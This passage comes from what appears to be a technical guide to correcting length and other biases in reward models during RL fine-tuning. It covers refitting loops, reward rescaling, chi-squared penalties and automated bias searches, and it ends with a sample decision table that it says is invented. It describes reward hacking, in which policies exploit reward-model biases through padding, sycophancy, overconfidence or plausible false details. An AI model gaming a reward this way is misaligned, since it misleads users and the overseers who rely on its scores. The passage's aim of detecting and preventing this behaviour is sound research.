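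| 0.5 | 78% | 26 |
| 1 | 37% | 54 |
| 2 | 1.8% | about 1,100 |
| 3 | 0.012% | about 162,000 |

With β = 0.02, the value in the GRPO runs by Lamparth and colleagues, the last row corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.06 points. Reward scores often differ by whole points, so the designer can't use reweighting to predict where such a run would end, but can use it to predict the early part of the path by choosing a larger β and stopping where the effective sample size gets too small.

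The forecast can also be wrong when the effective sample size is high. If the sample had missed the 400-word answer, the other four would have given an effective sample size of 3.8 and a forecast of 107 words. Averaging over hundreds of prompts doesn't fix this, because samples that miss rare high-scoring answers all bias the forecast toward the starting policy.

### Best-of-N selection and a trial run

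Best-of-N selection partly avoids that error because the winner is a true sample from the best-of-N policy, so averages over many prompts are right for that policy. But the best-of-N policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.2 for N = 64, and training with a light penalty can move the policy much further.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend either best-of-N selection or a short run of PPO or GRPO. A trial run should use the β and response limit planned for the full run. In Lamparth and colleagues' GRPO runs, which had a limit of 256 tokens, responses hardly lengthened even without a length penalty. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* used the same reward model with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and responses doubled in length. The policies, prompts and KL penalties also differed, but a tight limit can hide a drift toward longer responses.

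A short run can also end before the policy collapses. In *Unlocking the Critic*, the policy trained with the full length correction was most accurate at step 110, before its collapse. By then, its responses were 20% longer than at the start, and they stated their answer more than twice as often. Someone checking only accuracy at that point would have approved the correction.

### A loop for refitting the slope

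During training, the designer can estimate the slope again from the policy's latest responses:

1. Every 20 steps or so, sample several responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the current policy.
2. Score them with the original reward model and measure their lengths.
3. Subtract each prompt's average score and average length, then fit one slope, b_new, to what remains.
4. Move part of the way toward it: b ← (1 − η) · b + η · b_new, where η lies between 0 and 1.
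5. Train on r − b · z, with b fixed, until the next refit.

Step 2 uses the original reward because a slope fitted to the corrected reward measures only the remaining bias. Replacing b with that slope would undo most of the correction.

Step 4 prevents the slope from swinging back and forth. In the example by Lamparth and colleagues whose reward contains length squared, the starting policy's responses give a slope of 1. Training to the optimum on the reward corrected with that slope produces responses with a slope of 1.5. Correcting with 1.5 instead and training again from the same starting policy brings the slope back to 1, and the cycle repeats forever. With η = 0.5, the slope moves to 1.25 and stays there.

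Some evidence suggests that a correction fitted only once becomes less accurate as the policy changes. The stable runs in *Unlocking the Critic* used length offsets and a pass mark fitted on 512 responses. At first the reward accepted 0.5 to 1 percentage points more solutions than were correct, and by step 300 the excess was 4.5 to 5.4 points. The scoring network still ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones about as well as before, so the problem was that the pass mark no longer suited the policy's responses. The researchers never refitted the correction during a run, so they didn't test whether refitting would fix this.

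They did refit the offsets before another run, when they lowered the response limit from 5,120 to 4,096 tokens. The new offsets still left a gap of 0.049 between short and long solutions with the same outcome. They had to enlarge the offsets by 70% to close it, so each refit needs its own check.

Adding a second judge to the loop can help detect exploitation of biases other than length. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which studies rewards based on lists of criteria, tests the current policy every 20 steps on prompts unlike the training ones. The training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both score each response. If the gap between their scores grows while length stays flat, the policy has probably found something else to exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases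 in an AI judge to identify when exploitation begins, and explores using an agent to look for that point in training logs.

### What refitting costs

Slopes from small groups are noisy. With M prompts and G responses to each, the standard error of the within-prompt slope is

(spread of scores around the line) / (spread of lengths × √(M(G − 1)))

Suppose that, within each prompt, scores have a standard deviation of 1 point around the line fitted to score against length, and lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens. With one group of eight responses, the slope has a standard error of 0.76 points per hundred tokens, which is too large for the estimate to be useful. Fitting one shared slope to a batch of 128 such groups reduces the standard error to 0.067. Fitting a separate slope to each group also removes part of the useful signal, because even if length and score are unrelated, a line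 through eight responses explains a seventh of the variance in scores on average, and a line through four explains a third.

Whether an error of 0.067 matters depends on β. For two answers that differ in length by 100 tokens, it changes the optimal policy's odds between them by 14% when β = 0.5, but by a factor of 28 when β = 0.02. A small η averages out much of this noise but slows the response to real changes.

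Refitting also makes the training curve hard to read, because a rise in the corrected reward may come only from a change in b. The designer should also log the original reward and the reward corrected with the first b. In PPO, the value model must relearn its predictions after each refit.

The most serious problem with refitting arises when better answers are longer. Suppose the reward model's bias adds 0.4 points per hundred tokens throughout training. At the start, the extra words in longer answers improve them by 0.1 points per hundred tokens, so the fitted slope is 0.5. The policy then learns to use those words for useful details such as the sourdough feeding schedule, and the improvement rises to 0.6 points per hundred tokens. The fitted slope is now 1.0, and the refitting loop subtracts all of it, which removes the reward for the policy's improvement along with the bias.

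Padding tests separate the two parts. If an editor pads and trims the current policy's answers without changing their content, the score should move by 0.4 points per hundred tokens in both cases. These tests are too slow to run at every refit, so a practical rule is to let the loop make small changes and require a padding test before any large change.

The loop could also correct attributes other than length. For each new dataset, the method in *BiasReducer* selects which predefined attributes to correct and how strongly, then edits only the reward model's last layer. A designer could use the policy's latest responses as the new dataset, but would face the same problem of distinguishing bias from quality.

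### Scaling rewards by relative length

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* controls length without fitting a slope. Its method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, divides each reward by a number that grows with the response's length relative to its group:

R′ᵢ = Rᵢ / (1 + α · ℓᵢ/ℓ̄)

Here ℓᵢ is the length of response i and ℓ̄ is the average length in its group. The average is computed separately for each new group, so the standard moves with the policy and allows longer answers to prompts that need them. The strength α stays fixed. To choose it, the researchers try several values early in training and keep the largest one for which a response with the group's highest reward and average length still has a non-negative advantage in nearly all groups (99.9%, for example).

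Multiplication protects against very short, bad answers because a response with a reward near zero gains almost nothing from being short. A subtracted penalty, by contrast, favors brevity at any quality. The reward must not be negative, though, because dividing a negative reward by a larger number raises it, which would help the longer response. In the chat experiments, the researchers subtract a reference answer's score from each response's score and pass the difference through the logistic function. They do this to make training more stable, but it also keeps every reward between 0 and 1.

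They trained Qwen3-8B on prompts from Chatbot Arena. The table includes results on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts for which an AI judge grades the responses. These results do not use length control.

| Qwen3-8B | Before training | Standard GRPO | With rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard score | 77.2 | 90.6 | 92.8 |
| Arena-Hard mean tokens | 1,171 | 2,343 | 1,178 |
| AlpacaEval length-controlled win rate | 50.2% | 53.5% | 55.8% |
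| AlpacaEval mean tokens | 778 | 1,670 | 765 |

The GRPO policy wrote longer answers on Arena-Hard, so a judge's bias toward length can't explain the higher score with rescaling. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, standard GRPO lowered the length-controlled win rate from 40.1% to 33.9%, while rescaling raised it to 44.1%. Length was less stable on this model, growing from 1,139 to 1,377 tokens on Arena-Hard.

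The value of α for these chat runs is only 0.00133, compared with 0.33 for mathematics. An answer 50% longer than average has its reward reduced by less than 0.1% relative to an average-length one. This penalty matters only when rewards are close together near 1. Suppose an average-length answer beats the reference by 8 points and another, 50% longer, beats it by 10. The logistic function turns these leads into 0.9997 and 0.99995. Rescaling for length then lowers them to 0.9983 and 0.9980, so the shorter answer scores higher. If the leads were 0 and 2 points instead, the logistic values would be 0.50 and 0.88, and the penalty would make no practical difference. This may be why response length first rose during training and fell once the policy had improved.

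The method adapts to length without estimating whether length is a bias. It penalizes useful words and padding at the same rate. The two chat benchmarks don't measure confidence or sycophancy.

### Limiting how far the policy can move

A designer can also hold the policy closer to the responses on which the correction was accurate. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider a proxy reward that correlates with true reward under the starting policy. They define reward hacking as a case where optimization breaks that correlation and leaves the policy with a lower true reward than it started with. They replace the KL penalty with one on the chi-squared divergence:

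χ²(π ‖ π₀) = E₀[(π/π₀)²] − 1

The same quantity determines the effective sample size. When n is large, n responses from the starting policy estimate the behavior of π as well as n/(1 + χ²) responses from π itself. The designer can therefore use existing samples to forecast how a policy with a small χ² will behave.

The penalty works by taming extreme scores. Under the KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies a response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r′/β). Under a chi-squared penalty of strength β/2, the factor is

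1 + (r′ − E₀[r′])/β

as long as this isn't negative for any response. The two nearly agree for small score differences, but one is exponential and the other a straight line. In the earlier example of low average error, the KL penalty let the share of padded responses grow from 0.1% to 52%. With the same β, the chi-squared penalty would hold it at 0.8%. It would hold back rare excellent answers just as firmly.

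Laidlaw and colleagues prove that optimizing with this penalty can guarantee an improvement in the unknown true reward. In benchmark environments, they found that results depended less on the penalty's strength than they did with the KL penalty, and true reward was often higher. For tasks with many steps, they apply it to the whole distribution of situations and actions that a policy produces, which they estimate with a second network.

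Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn the same assumption into a contest. An adversary picks the worst reward that still has a given correlation with the proxy, the policy trains to do well on it, and the two alternate. For single responses, a short calculation gives the adversary's best result. Measure both rewards in standard deviations within prompts under the starting policy, and let ρ be their correlation. If the policy raises the proxy by g, the true reward could change by as little as

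ρ · g − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − g²)

If the correlation ρ is 0.7 and proxy scores are normally distributed, the worst-case change is +0.10 after training with a KL penalty until the proxy has risen by 1 standard deviation. At 1.5 standard deviations, the worst case is −0.73. A correlation of 0.7 therefore guarantees an improvement only for modest amounts of optimization.

In five environments, the max–min policies had better worst-case rewards than ORPO, the algorithm from *Correlated Proxies*. They were trained to maximize worst-case reward, though, and the worst reward an adversary can construct may not resemble anything people want. Both methods also require a designer to estimate ρ from human ratings. Both protect average true reward, so a policy could still become more sycophantic while its average improves.

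### Choosing the features to track

Lamparth and colleagues advise tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the optimized policy's responses. They collected 14,375 answers by eight language models to posts whose writers Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the writer were on average 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjustment for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage siding with the user, although the GRPO experiment found no significant change in sycophancy. The biases that Fein and colleagues identified suggest also tracking resemblance to particular models' style and sensitivity to the order of answers.

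Searching with a language model can find features that nobody thought to list. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) gives a language model a sample of responses with their reward scores and asks which attributes the high-scoring ones share. Other models then rewrite responses to add or remove each attribute while changing as little else as possible. An attribute counts as a bias if adding it raises the reward while an AI judge prefers the version without it. The search keeps the most promising attributes, generates variations of them and repeats the test.

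The search produced 17 candidates when applied to Skywork-Llama-8B on 20 topics, and 10 of them held up on new prompts. One began as a guess about spelling mistakes and ended as a preference for triple spaces between words. Another led the researchers to add plausible false details to answers about made-up events, which raised the reward by 2.5 points on average, although the judge preferred those versions only 16% of the time. Some preferences were specific to a topic. For example, the reward model favored lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mixture of prompts.

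*RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a human check to a similar search. It keeps a candidate feature only if the reward model's preference within the pair differs from people's and the score changes when an edit adds or removes the feature. For a length correction, it makes sense to search the trial run's responses twice, once with the original reward and once with the corrected one. Any feature with a larger effect on the corrected score than on the original belongs on the list.

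### From a strength sweep to a decision

The checklist by Lamparth and colleagues also covers the spread of rewards before and after the correction, at least two starting policies from different model families, and error bands. A designer should also vary the strength of the correction by training on the reward r − c · b · z for several values of c, the fraction of the correction applied.

The sweep distinguishes two causes of a fall in true reward. If the correction targets a real bias but is too large, true reward rises at small c and then falls. The mathematical runs in *Unlocking the Critic* had this pattern, and the weakest of the three corrections gave the highest final accuracy. If the correction removes something useful, true reward falls from the start, so no correction strength improves it. This happens on an equal mix of the Berlin and sourdough questions, where true reward falls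 by 0.06 points at half strength and 0.11 at full strength. The remedy is then to use a different correction for each type of prompt. In both cases, the spread of rewards within prompts should be the same at every c, or the sweep will also vary the effective KL penalty.

The number of questions needs to be planned around the margin of error. With 1,000 questions per policy and accuracy near 60%, the 95% margin on a difference between two policies is 4.3 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 4,600 questions per policy, or fewer if the policies tend to answer the same questions correctly. Adding questions doesn't reduce the variation between training runs, so the comparison also needs several training seeds.

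The table below shows invented results from testing a slope of 1.2 points per hundred tokens, fitted on preference data, with two starting policies. Overconfidence is mean stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points. "Gives in" is how often the policy abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The margins are 2 percentage points for overconfidence and for every percentage, and 0.1 for the slope.

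| Starting policy | Strength c | Mean tokens | Slope left | Readers prefer it to c = 0 | Accuracy | Overconfidence | Gives in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 310 | +0.8 | – | 62% | 18 | 21% |
| A | 0.5 | 262 | +0.1 | 55% | 62% | 19 | 21% |
| A | 1 | 204 | −0.5 | 48% | 56% | 27 | 23% |
| B | 0 | 285 | +1.3 | – | 58% | 20 | 25% |
| B | 0.5 | 259 | +0.6 | 53% | 58% | 20 | 24% |
| B | 1 | 221 | −0.1 | 54% | 57% | 21 | 26% |

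Suppose the designer set the rules before training. The corrected policy can ship only if readers prefer it by more than the margin, the remaining slope is within 0.2 of zero, and no other measure worsens by more than 3 points. If readers prefer the policy at some correction strength but it doesn't meet every rule, the designer refits the correction. If quality falls at every strength, the designer rejects the correction.

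For policy A, the full-strength correction fails because it leaves a penalty on length, and the policy becomes less accurate and much more overconfident. Half strength passes, so the full correction was too strong. For policy B, half strength leaves too much bias, but full strength passes. A team that uses only policy A can deploy the half-strength correction after confirming the result on new prompts, since the team chose it as the best of several results. A team that wants one correction for both policies should refit it, since neither strength passes for both.

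A pass covers only the features in the table, on the kinds of prompts tested. If policy A had started to invent quotations from officials, only the readers' preference column might have shown it. An automated search that finds nothing is also inconclusive. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for surface patterns that predict human choices, tested 95 candidates on one part of RewardBench 2 and found none that were significant. The patterns may be absent, or the method may be unable to express them. Before signing off, someone should also read a few hundred of the trained policy's responses without a list of features to check.
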